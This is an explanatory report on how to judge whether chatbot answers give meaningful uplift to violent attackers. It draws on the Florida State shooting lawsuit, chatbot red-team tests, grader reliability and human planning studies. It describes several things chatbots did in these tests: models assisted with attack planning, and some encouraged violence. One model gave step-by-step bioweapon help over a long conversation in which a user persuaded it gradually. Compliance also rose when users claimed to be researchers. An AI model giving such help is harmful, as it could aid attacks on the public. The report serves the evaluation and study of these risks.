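# Judging whether a language model's output gives meaningful help to violent attackers: who decides, and how reliable the estimates are

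## What is meaningful uplift, and what is it compared with?

Uplift is the extra ability that an AI model gives someone who wants to do harm, beyond what other sources already offer. A dispute about uplift reached a federal court in Florida in May 2026, when the family of Tiru Chabba sued OpenAI. Chabba was one of two people killed in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and the family claimed that the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, had helped the accused gunman plan the attack. According to CNA (2026), OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given factual answers with information anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged harmful activity.

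Neither statement settles how much difference the chatbot made. A person helped by a model might have managed without it, and public information can still be hard for a particular person to find or apply. Judging uplift therefore requires comparing what someone could do with the model and without it, though usually only one of these can be observed. Developers of large language models, such as ChatGPT, try to make this comparison before releasing a model, mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Several have published safety frameworks that tie a model's release to uplift thresholds. Police and courts face a similar problem after an attack.

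### The four parts of the comparison

A claim of uplift needs to specify the person being helped, the task, the baseline, and how large a gain counts as meaningful. The baseline is what the same person could do with other available sources, usually the open internet without a model. Changing any of the four may change the answer. For example, a model that helps a student solve a problem may add nothing for a chemist who solved it years ago. It may also help that student much more than a search engine would, but no more than another chatbot.

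*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) specifies all four parts. The researchers, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, tested whether a model helped non-experts to plan CBRN attacks on paper. For the chemical scenarios, they admitted people who had completed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had no degree in it. The comparison group had the internet and a traditional search engine. Participants had to plan several stages of an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties, and specialists scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers called an improvement "material" if it was both statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, and large enough to be meaningful. Each of these choices is open to argument,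 including the 100-casualty threshold and the exclusion of people with no training, but readers can see what the result is about.

Institutions often don't specify how much uplift counts as meaningful. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published policies, describes a framework that uses "material uplift" in its thresholds for both CBRN weapons and cyberattacks but doesn't define how much uplift is material. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes a similar gap in some assessments of biological risk, where undefined terms make it hard to judge how much a model improves people's abilities and how many people could make use of it. In biology, even the baseline is hard to measure. Experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted pointed to uncertain data and to tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that laboratory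 workers learn by practice and seldom write down.

Uplift is meaningful if it is large enough to matter for a decision, so the threshold varies with the decision. A company considering an extra filter can reasonably act on a smaller effect than a government considering a ban.

### Difference, ratio and number of attacks

Write p₀ for the probability that an actor succeeds at the task with the baseline sources alone, and p₁ for the probability with the model added. Write N₀ and N₁ for the number of attempts without and with the model. Uplift then has three measures:

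- difference in success: p₁ − p₀
- risk ratio: p₁ / p₀
- expected extra successful attacks: N₁p₁ − N₀p₀

Suppose that one model raises an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 4%, and another raises it from 40% to 44%. The first model has the higher risk ratio, 2 compared with 1.1, but the second has the larger absolute effect. It adds four percentage points rather than two, which over 1,000 attempts means 40 extra successes rather than 20. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers state increases in risk in absolute terms for this reason, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Catastrophes are so rare that nobody knows their absolute probability well, but *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that relative comparisons can be informative even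 then.

A model can also change how many people attempt an attack. The table adds a hypothetical case in which the model raises the number of attempts without changing the chance of success.

| Effect of the model | p₀ | p₁ | N₀ | N₁ | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles a small chance | 2% | 4% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 points | 2.0 | 20 |
| Slightly raises a large chance | 40% | 44% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 points | 1.1 | 40 |
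| Adds attempts only | 40% | 40% | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0 | 1.0 | 80 |

In this example, a model that only increases the number of attempts causes the most harm, even though nobody learns anything from it. An experiment that assigns participants a task and scores their work cannot detect this effect, because the researchers set the number of attempts.

The two routes separate neatly in the algebra:

N₁p₁ − N₀p₀ = N₀(p₁ − p₀) + (N₁ − N₀)p₁

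On the right, N₀(p₁ − p₀) is the extra successes among people who would have tried anyway, and (N₁ − N₀)p₁ is all the successes among people who would not have. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break risk down similarly. They multiply the number of actors by the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. They estimate all of this first for attackers who make little or no use of AI. A full account should include damage because a model might make each attack worse without changing the number of attacks.

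Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the combined effect of both routes in a scenario where an individual or a group of up to five tries to start an epidemic. Righetti assumed that a future AI system would raise the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who could do the laboratory work from about 1% to about 11%, that it would also help with operational planning, and that each capable person in this group would become twice as likely to try. Under these assumptions, the annual probability of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to about 1%. That increase is less than one percentage point, but it amounts to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The inputs are largely judgement and the ranges are wide (the 90% interval for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%), so the estimate is more useful as an illustration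 of how the factors multiply than as a forecast.

### Harmful answers and public facts

An answer can be accurate, detailed and alarming to read without raising p₁ above p₀. The person may have known it already, or may have been one search away from it. Or the answer may concern a step that was never the obstacle. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, make both points about biological weapons: a model that supplies what is already on Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk, and access to information may not be a major barrier in the first place. Gupta and colleagues saw harmful content and uplift come apart in their own data. By one of their measures the model gave expert-level instructions across the CBRN domains, yet they confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. (A failure to confirm uplift is weaker than proof of its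 absence, and depends on how large an effect the study could have detected.)

A model can also provide uplift when every fact it gives is already public. Suppose the facts needed for a task are spread across forty documents, three of which are wrong. A trained and patient reader would eventually work out what to do. A model might sort through the documents in an afternoon, leave out the wrong ones, explain why a first attempt failed and adapt the result to the person's circumstances. It might also encourage a discouraged person to continue. This fits Gupta and colleagues' description of uplift as a saving in the time, skill, judgement or tacit knowledge that a non-expert needs to turn dispersed information into a coherent plan.

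Sceptics reply that anything a would-be terrorist does with a chatbot could eventually be done with Google Scholar. The LessWrong essay *a call for a quantitative report card for ai bioterrorism* answers that capability should be measured by the resources a task takes, such as time, rather than treated as something a person either has or lacks. That seems right, and it fits the formulas. If a model cuts a year of work to a month, p₁ rises for a person who faces a deadline, and N₁ rises because it now includes people who would otherwise have given up or never started. A committed attacker with unlimited time would only be ready sooner.

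The two sides often disagree about whether someone who could have found the information elsewhere would have done so. OpenAI's statement about the Florida answers addresses only whether the information was available. To conclude that there was no uplift, one must also assume that the same person would have looked for the same information, found it and used it. Brown makes that assumption in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, a commentary in the magazine *Reason*, arguing that the accused man could have got everything from a basic search and that a motivated criminal does not give up because a chatbot declines to answer. The assumption is plausible for simple facts, but much less so for technical material that is scattered and partly wrong, where somebody has to test it.

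### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

In policy debates, the same comparison applied to society as a whole is called marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues gave the fullest early account of it in February 2024, in a debate about open models, whose weights (the numerical parameters that make a model work) anyone can download. They asked how much such models add to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They said an analyst should identify the threat, describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state the uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete.

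The concept of marginal risk does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The concept does help regulators avoid treating a chatbot as dangerous for reciting an encyclopaedia they consider harmless. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise says that a model adds very little risk if it merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. It also acknowledges that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with such baselines, more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues asked for this.

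Including other AI models in the baseline can hide a cumulative rise in risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Suppose an attacker's chance of success starts at 2%, each new model raises it by one percentage point, and developers tolerate an increase of up to two points. Every release passes if it is compared with the best existing model, yet after five releases the chance has risen to 7%. If releases were compared with the original 2%, the third would already have exceeded the limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens the process to a frog in slowly heating water.

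Companies had written versions of this into policy. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI reasoned that if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, strict safeguards on their own model do little to lower the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can verify that a rival's model fits this description. They add that some risks grow with the number of users, and that a person may combine two models to do what neither would allow alone.

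A European principle for transport requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This is also a judgement relative to a baseline, but it permits no increase in risk, so the baseline can only stay the same or become safer. If a rule permits a small increase each time, the risk can keep growing. For open models the error is also permanent, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release against the previous one.

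Another LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, more bluntly treats the idea as an excuse to go on building dangerous systems because others are building them. Some arithmetic supports the worry. If three developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing the same disaster, the chance that at least one does so is 87.5%. With only two developers it would be 75%, so each of the three can truthfully report a marginal contribution of 12.5 percentage points. Those contributions add up to 37.5 points, which leaves 50 points of the total risk unreported.

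The post-AI baseline is still the right one for a developer that wants to know what withholding a single model would achieve. A government, or an industry acting together, can change more than one release, so it needs the pre-AI baseline. A developer that reports only the uplift over the post-AI baseline, which is the smaller number, leaves out the number that others need. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also warns that a company counting its competitors' expected models in the baseline may behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to.

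The baseline itself also changes. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their links, which is presumably why a study has to specify a traditional search engine. And people who are used to chatbots may search less well without them than people did a few years ago. If so, p₀ falls and measured uplift rises even though the model is no better.

### Weapons that need skill and attacks that need little

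Most of this literature is about mass-casualty weapons, where skill is the main barrier. Righetti reports that the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is technical difficulty, which also keeps the number of attempts low. Such an attack depends on a threat chain, a series of steps that can each fail. If five independent steps each succeed half the time, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. Help that makes one step certain raises this to about 6%, and making two steps certain raises it to 12.5%. Because p₀ is so low, there is a lot of room for uplift, and researchers can look for it by testing skills.

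Shootings and stabbings are different because the attacker may already be likely to succeed without a model. If someone who has the intent and the weapon would hurt somebody 80% of the time, the risk ratio cannot exceed 1.25, because p₁, the probability of success with the model's help, cannot exceed 1. Any help from a model must therefore come mostly through planning, which may affect how many people the attacker harms, or through resolve, which affects whether there is an attack at all. Brown's argument that the information could be found with a search applies to planning but not to resolve.

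The allegations in the Florida case so far suggest opposite effects on the accused man's resolve. According to the press report *LAWSUIT* (EIN Presswire, 2026), the family's complaint says the chatbot "bonded" with him. Brown notes that, according to the same complaint, ChatGPT advised him to see a therapist and twice directed him to a suicide prevention hotline. A chatbot that talks some users out of violence and strengthens the resolve of others could make N₁ higher or lower than N₀, and we can't determine which from one man's chat logs.

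The family's lawyers also make a complaint that is more about a missed warning than about help. In WFSU's *Family of FSU shooting victim files lawsuit naming gunman and OpenAI* (2026), one of them, Amy Willbanks, argued that a human who had been told the same things as the chatbot would have alerted somebody. This argument implicitly changes the baseline from a search engine to a human confidant. A chatbot that alerts nobody gives an attacker no more ability than a search engine would, but it removes a chance of being stopped that confiding in a person would have created.

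### An answer, a model and an attack

People talk about the uplift from a single answer, from a whole model or in a past attack, and different institutions judge each. Developers judge single answers when they train a model to refuse. OpenAI says it draws the line at requests that could "meaningfully enable violence", according to CNA. Red teams (people who probe a model for harmful behaviour), campaign groups and subject specialists also grade answers. Developers assess whole models under their safety frameworks, as do government institutes and outside researchers, and legislatures set their own thresholds when they define catastrophic risk in statute. Police, prosecutors and courts judge past attacks. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation in April 2026, a few weeks before the Chabba family sued.

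A verdict on one of these does not carry over to another. A grade for an answer contains no information about p₀, so it cannot establish uplift by itself. For a whole model, the natural measure is the expected number of extra attacks. For a past attack, it is the chance that the attack would not have happened without the model. Among users who succeed, the share who would have failed without the model is (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, provided that the model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked. If the success rate rises from 2% to 4%, that share is one half. If it rises from 40% to 44%, the share is only one in eleven, although the same number of attempts produces twice as many extra attacks. A model that causes more extra attacks overall can therefore be less likely to have caused any particular attack. These shares are also averages over many users, so they may fit a single defendant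 badly.

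## What can be learned from grading a model's answers?

The cheapest way to look for uplift is to ask a model harmful questions and grade its answers, which requires no volunteers or laboratory. A campaign group, a counter-terrorism organisation and a commercial red team all published such tests in 2026. Most of their headline figures are compliance rates, the share of harmful requests that a model answers rather than refuses. These rates don't measure uplift on their own, because uplift also depends on the quality of the answers and on what attackers could do without the model.

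### From prompts to a percentage

The tester lists the kinds of help an attacker might want, writes prompts for each kind, sends every prompt to every model and saves the answers. Graders then score each answer against a rubric, a written set of scoring rules. A full rubric covers four qualities:

- refusal: whether the model declined, answered, or did some of each
- accuracy: whether the content is true
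- specificity: whether the content is detailed enough to follow
- actionability: whether the person asking could act on it

The tester then has to combine the scores, and the result depends on the formula. Suppose each of the last three qualities gets a score from 0 to 1. An answer that is detailed and easy to follow but wrong scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for the other two. The average is an alarming 0.67, but the product is 0, which is closer to the truth because instructions that cannot work don't help anyone. Hadley (2026) likewise argues in *Guardrails Under Test* that "confident nonsense" provides no uplift at all.

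A simpler test measures only the first quality, by counting how often the model answers. It is much quicker and doesn't require a chemist.

### How often chatbots help

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN on *Killer Apps*, a test of ten chatbots. According to Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*, the researchers ran 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, using invented profiles, some of them for minors, and collected 720 responses. The simulated users hinted at violence and then asked about places and weapons. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the scenarios reflected real types of attack in the United States and the European Union, including school shootings and knife attacks.

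The blog post *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes* reprints the report's finding that eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses. Perplexity assisted every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not, in 68% and 54% of responses respectively. On average, the ten chatbots enabled violence about three-quarters of the time and discouraged it in 12% of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*.

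OpenAI called the method "flawed and misleading". Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* also describes the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour, and reports that Google and OpenAI said they had already replaced the models tested. If each chatbot gave 72 of the 720 responses, the 95% confidence interval for My AI's refusal rate is roughly 43% to 66%, so the data don't show whether My AI refuses more often than it helps. The true interval is probably wider, since answers within one scenario are likely to resemble each other. But sampling error of that size could not explain the difference between Claude and Perplexity.

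A bigger problem with reading the results as uplift is that the key findings include no baseline. Nobody ran the same questions through a search engine. Perplexity, which came out worst, is a search tool that writes answers from web pages, so its 100% may be little evidence that it gave users anything they could not have found anyway. The scoring was also coarse. According to Voronoi's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Help Troubled Users Plan Violence*, the researchers sorted responses into three groups, one of them "assisted". A category like that groups a public map with detailed advice.

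The findings on encouragement are more informative in one respect, because a chatbot can express an opinion on a user's plans and a search engine doesn't. Claude discouraged the simulated attacker in 76% of its responses, while Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, explicitly encouraged violence in seven cases. Such responses might affect a real attacker's resolve, but the test couldn't measure this because the users were researchers playing a part. *Killer Apps* shows that most of these chatbots failed to act on signs of violent intent, but not how much more an attacker could have done with their help.

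### Adding a web search to the comparison

The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark does include a kind of baseline. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit whose executive director is Hadley, launched it in July 2026. His team listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models, including two whose safety training other people had deliberately removed. They worded each request three ways: with a stated intent to do harm, with no stated purpose, and with a claim to be a researcher. Every prompt was a single question with no follow-up.

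Hadley's article shows that almost 2,500 is the number of graded responses, although Tech Against Terrorism's press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), gives it as the number of prompts. That is about 92 responses per model, or three or four for each kind of misuse. With three framings of each question, this is close to one question per kind.

Models refused outright in 57% of responses. In another 15% they gave what Hadley calls hedged compliance, which opens with a refusal and then supplies the content. A grader who read only the first line would have put the refusal rate at 72%. About a third of all responses gave "usable uplift", by which Tech Against Terrorism means real assistance beyond what an ordinary search would easily return. The organisation warns that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating". Roughly a quarter of the 43% of responses that were not outright refusals gave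 no usable uplift, so compliance and uplift differ even within this dataset.

To set the baseline, the team had a software agent run equivalent web searches and gather what a competent person would find in a comparable time. Graders then scored the difference between that material and the model's answer. This is better than having no comparison, but the result depends on how well the agent searches. A poor agent would miss public material and make the model look more helpful than it is. A very good one might make the model look less helpful than it is, by doing some of the sorting and summarising that an untrained person would struggle with. In both cases, the graders are comparing two texts, not measuring what a person would have done with each.

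Hadley also reports that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information, and that nine produced accurate, actionable content. A count based on "at least one" answer is sensitive to grading errors. Suppose each model gave 20 answers on these weapons, all harmless, and graders wrongly marked 3% of them as going beyond public information. Each model would have a 46% chance of at least one false mark, and about 12 of the 27 would be wrongly counted. The real error rate could be much lower, but neither the article nor the press release identifies the graders or reports how often they agreed.

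Stated intent had a large effect on compliance, which was 17% when the user announced a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research, though the technical content of the request was identical. These two figures probably exclude hedged compliance. If they counted anything short of a full refusal, and the three framings were equally common, the version with no stated purpose would need a rate of about 70% to bring the average to 43%. A real attacker can choose the framing and try again. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of an answer, five attempts would get at least one answer 61% of the time. Attempts aren't independent in practice, but a refusal rate on single questions still overstates the protection against a persistent user.

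This is why Hadley calls every figure a lower bound. That is reasonable for compliance on the questions his team asked, but less so for uplift, because a weak baseline or a generous grader would raise the figure. It also doesn't follow that the average over all 152 kinds of misuse would be higher, because the 26 were not chosen at random.

A test's compliance rate also depends on its mix of questions. Models refused about 80% of requests on explosives but only about a third of those on edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. If four-fifths of a test's prompts concerned explosives and the rest concerned edged weapons, the compliance rate would be about 29%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 57%, even though the models behaved the same way. The higher rate would not necessarily mean more uplift, because low-technology attacks are harder to make easier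 with a model's help.

The two models stripped of their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, leaving these two out would lower the share of responses that were not full refusals from 43% to about 39%. Hadley notes that stripping a model's safety training can also degrade its performance. A stripped model may therefore answer more questions but give worse answers. Its compliance rate would make it look more dangerous because the rate does not measure the quality of the answers.

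### Single questions and long conversations

In February 2026, testers at Alice, a company that sells safety services for generative AI, played a lone individual who talked with several leading models about biological, chemical and explosive weapons, at first only hinting at a harmful purpose. They used persuasion but no technical tricks. Klempner, who works at Alice, describes the exercise in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (2026), written for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research network.

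Doctoral-level specialists in chemistry and biology checked the outputs and ranked them for safety, veracity and actionability. They counted an output as a failure if it was both highly unsafe and operationally actionable. This is a stricter test than asking whether the model replied, and the veracity check helps identify answers that sound confident but are wrong. In one 54-page session, a model gave detailed help with every stage from acquiring dangerous biological material to using it. The model never stopped, and each request looked reasonable given the one before.

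A grader who saw these answers one at a time might have passed many of them. Klempner also describes the opposite pattern, in which a model refuses one step and helps with the next. The user could then get most of what they wanted even if half the answers were refusals. A grader has to assess the whole conversation to see either pattern. The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are developing a benchmark that uses a rubric to grade whole conversations, according to Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*.

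Klempner doesn't report how many conversations the testers held or how many failed, so the article shows that such failures can happen but not how often. It also has no baseline for what people could do without a model. Klempner argues that the model supplies a missing "bridge" between having information and acting on it, but nobody in the exercise tried to act on the information, with or without the model. The testers may also have known more than the lone individual they were playing, including which question to ask next.

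Grading real conversations avoids some of this artificiality, because users rather than testers choose the questions. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons in the summer of 2025. Scientists and defence experts later reviewed such exchanges for accuracy and helpfulness. The sample is still selective, since experts can review only conversations that somebody noticed. As for the baseline, Pearl's article suggests that reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models for now.

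### Whether two experts give the same grade

All these grades rest on judgement, so it matters whether a second expert would have given the same ones. The percentage of answers on which two experts agree is a misleading measure of this when dangerous answers are rare, because two people who grade nearly everything "no uplift" will agree nearly all the time.

Suppose two experts each read the same 100 answers. Each marks seven as giving uplift, and they agree on 90 of the 100.

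| | Expert B: uplift | Expert B: no uplift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: uplift | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Expert A: no uplift | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

Agreement of 90% sounds good. But if each expert had picked seven answers at random, they would both have said "uplift" with probability 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049 and both have said "no uplift" with probability 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649. Chance alone would produce agreement of about 87%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of inter-rater agreement, compares the agreement observed (pₒ) with the agreement expected by chance (pₑ):

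κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23

(The unrounded pₑ is 0.8698.) A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These experts' kappa is below 0.25. If each had marked half of the answers as uplift and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.8.

The low figure matters in practice because the reported rate of uplift depends on how the two experts' grades are combined. Of the seven answers that worried Expert A, only two worried Expert B. The same grades would give a rate of 2% if an answer counts as uplift only when both experts say so, and 12% if one expert is enough.

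Kappa tends to be low when one category is rare, even if the experts are careful, and it is imprecise with so few positive cases. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around 0.23 runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so two experts who grade 100 answers like these learn very little about how well they agree. They need more answers, or a sample that deliberately includes more borderline and dangerous ones. Publishing the whole table also helps, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two chemists with the same training may make the same mistake.

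Few published figures show how closely experts agree when they rate dangerous outputs. Digital Public Square says that *Killer Apps* used human annotation and expert validation, but the key findings give no measure of agreement. Klempner's article gives none for the Alice specialists, and Hadley's gives none for the benchmark. Given what these publications report, the raters' kappa could be 0.2 or 0.8, so it is hard to know how reliable a figure like "a third of responses" is.

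### When another model does the grading

Having people read thousands of answers is expensive, so testers often use a second language model to grade them. They give it the rubric, the prompt and the answer, and it returns a score. To calibrate this grader, testers have experts score a sample of the same answers by hand and compare the two sets of scores. They rewrite the rubric where the grader goes wrong, then repeat the comparison on answers not used in the rewriting, because reusing the same answers would make the grader look more accurate than it is.

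A grading model can underrate or overrate the danger of an answer. It may mistake an opening apology for a refusal and miss the help that follows. It may also score a fluent but wrong answer as dangerous, because technical terms, exact quantities and numbered steps look like expertise, and a grader without knowledge of the subject has little else to judge by. If the grader was trained on much the same texts as the model under test, it may reproduce the same errors and mark wrong answers as correct.

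False alarms distort the measured rate of dangerous answers most when such answers are rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, an automated grader that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 140 answers, 45 dangerous and 95 harmless. The measured rate would be 14% when the true rate is 5%, and about two-thirds of the flagged answers would be harmless. The grader's makers could truthfully claim 90% accuracy, because it classifies 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly, but a grader that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate.

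Testers can correct for this if they know the error rates. Write f for the share of answers flagged, s for the share of dangerous answers that the grader catches, and a for the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then the true share of dangerous answers is

(f − a) / (s − a) = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

The correction is only as accurate as the calibration. If experts had checked 200 harmless answers and found that the grader wrongly flagged 20, the false-alarm rate could be between about 6% and 14%. The corrected share of dangerous answers would then range from nearly 10% down to zero.

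Some calibration samples are much smaller than that. Inspect Evals' *CTI-REALM*, a test from around 2026 of whether models can write rules for detecting cyberattacks, uses a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, to grade part of the work. Its developers calibrated this grader against human labels on 20 samples, all from one run of a single model. Even if a grader matched the human on all 20, its true error rate could be as high as about 14%, and it might do worse on a model that writes in a different style. *CTI-REALM* can also score some of the rules by comparing their results with known answers. Nobody can safely check a weapon design that way, so calibrating a grader for a weapons test depends on experts, and how often those experts agree with each other is seldom known.

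A compromise that saves expert time is to have the grading model sort the answers and experts read everything it flags. This removes most false alarms. To estimate how many dangerous answers the grader missed, the experts must also read a random sample of those it passed.

### What a chemist sees and what a police officer sees

Experts can disagree because one of them is wrong, or because they are looking for different things. A chemist or virologist can judge whether an answer is true and complete. Police officers, soldiers and terrorism researchers know more about what attackers try, where they give up and what gets them caught.

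If an answer correctly describes a laboratory procedure, a chemist may rate it as highly dangerous because nothing is missing. A terrorism researcher may think of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Klempner cites it as a group that had resources and motivation but still failed frequently because so much of the work depended on tacit knowledge. The chemist has no particular basis for scoring an answer that contains no science but helps someone avoid attention, and may dismiss it as common sense. A police officer may recognise in that answer the point at which similar plots usually came to light.

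The long session in the Alice test covered science as well as other material, such as how to evade the authorities. Specialists in chemistry and biology were well qualified to check the science, but less qualified to judge whether the rest was "operationally actionable". The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark starts with a list of misuses that terrorism specialists drew up, so its claims of technical accuracy need a chemist's confirmation.

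A low kappa between a chemist and a police officer therefore doesn't mean that either graded badly. It makes more sense to score technical soundness and operational usefulness separately, and to measure agreement within each profession. The test's designers must then decide how to combine the two scores. If chemists find 10% of answers technically sound and police officers find 10% operationally useful, the share that is both could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

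Operational experts also disagree about how much AI helps terrorists. GNET (2026), which also published Klempner's article, carries an essay arguing that AI companies concentrate on mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, and pay too little attention to terrorists who already use AI for recruitment and planning. Hadley agrees, and says his organisation has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. But another GNET article found that none of the cases public at the time seemed to show AI providing a capability that would have been hard to get otherwise. These claims are compatible, because attackers can use AI in a plot they could have carried out without it, and a count of cases doesn't show how often that happened.

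Hadley argues that small pieces of help and encouragement add up over a long exchange, so it is a mistake to search for one decisive disclosure. Klempner proposes that each time the effort a plot requires doubles, about half of the would-be attackers drop out. If so, the number who persist is inversely proportional to the effort, and even small savings would matter. A model that cut the effort by 20% would leave 25% more people still trying. Klempner offers no data to support this rule, and grading a model's answers cannot test it, whoever does the grading. To find out how much effort a model saves, researchers have to watch people attempt the task with and without it.

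## Do people with a model write better attack plans?

The safest way to study how people work with and without a model is to have them plan an attack on paper. Researchers give some participants a model and the internet, and the others only the internet. Everyone gets the same kind of task and the same deadline. Experts then score the plans, ideally without knowing who had a model, and the researchers compare the groups' scores. The internet-only group provides a baseline, which testers lack when they only grade a model's answers.

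Between 2024 and 2026, published results went from no measurable difference between people with and without a model to scores about two and a half times as high for those with one. Better models probably explain part of the change. But the studies also differed in who took part, whether the model could refuse and how the experts scored the plans, so the results don't form a single trend.

### Small or uncertain effects in the first studies

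*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early planning study at RAND, an American research organisation, that used two models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played groups planning a biological attack. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet and a different model each. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

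Four biology specialists scored each plan's biological feasibility from 1 to 9, and four security specialists did the same for its operational feasibility. They met for two days to discuss their scores before settling on final ones. (Mouton and colleagues don't mention hiding from them which teams had a model.) The overall score, called viability, was the geometric mean of the two:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

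This formula gives a plan that is strong on one side and very weak on the other a lower score than an ordinary average would. One team with a model scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability of 2.37 instead of 2.88.

The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 64% of the time. With so few teams, the result is compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval implied by the published figures runs from about 1.2 points lower with a model to 0.8 points higher. No plan came close to what the scale defines as satisfactory.

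The results of three extra teams show how much a plan's score depended on who wrote it. Two of the teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and although they had a model, their plans ranked last and third from last of all 15. The third team specialised in getting models to ignore their safeguards, and it got the highest score. But Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of the academic literature. Only four experts scored that plan, and they skipped the discussion stage, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

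The models' safeguards also affected the result. One model refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to searching the web. The other answered more readily, but its users lost time getting round its safeguards and checking its answers. The study therefore measured how useful the models were with safeguards, and they may be much more useful without them.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The biologists who were given GPT-4 used a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version.

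Participants had up to five hours for five separate research tasks, one for each stage from choosing an idea to releasing an agent, but they did not write a complete plan. Each task concerned a different agent, so nobody could combine the answers into a real plan. A specialist scored the answers without knowing who had used the model, a second specialist confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again.

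With the model, accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and by 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. OpenAI described the gain in accuracy as "at most a mild uplift". None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, though OpenAI noted in a footnote that the accuracy result would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only measure. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, notes that researchers would then have judged the chatbot a potential aid to people who want to create biological threats.

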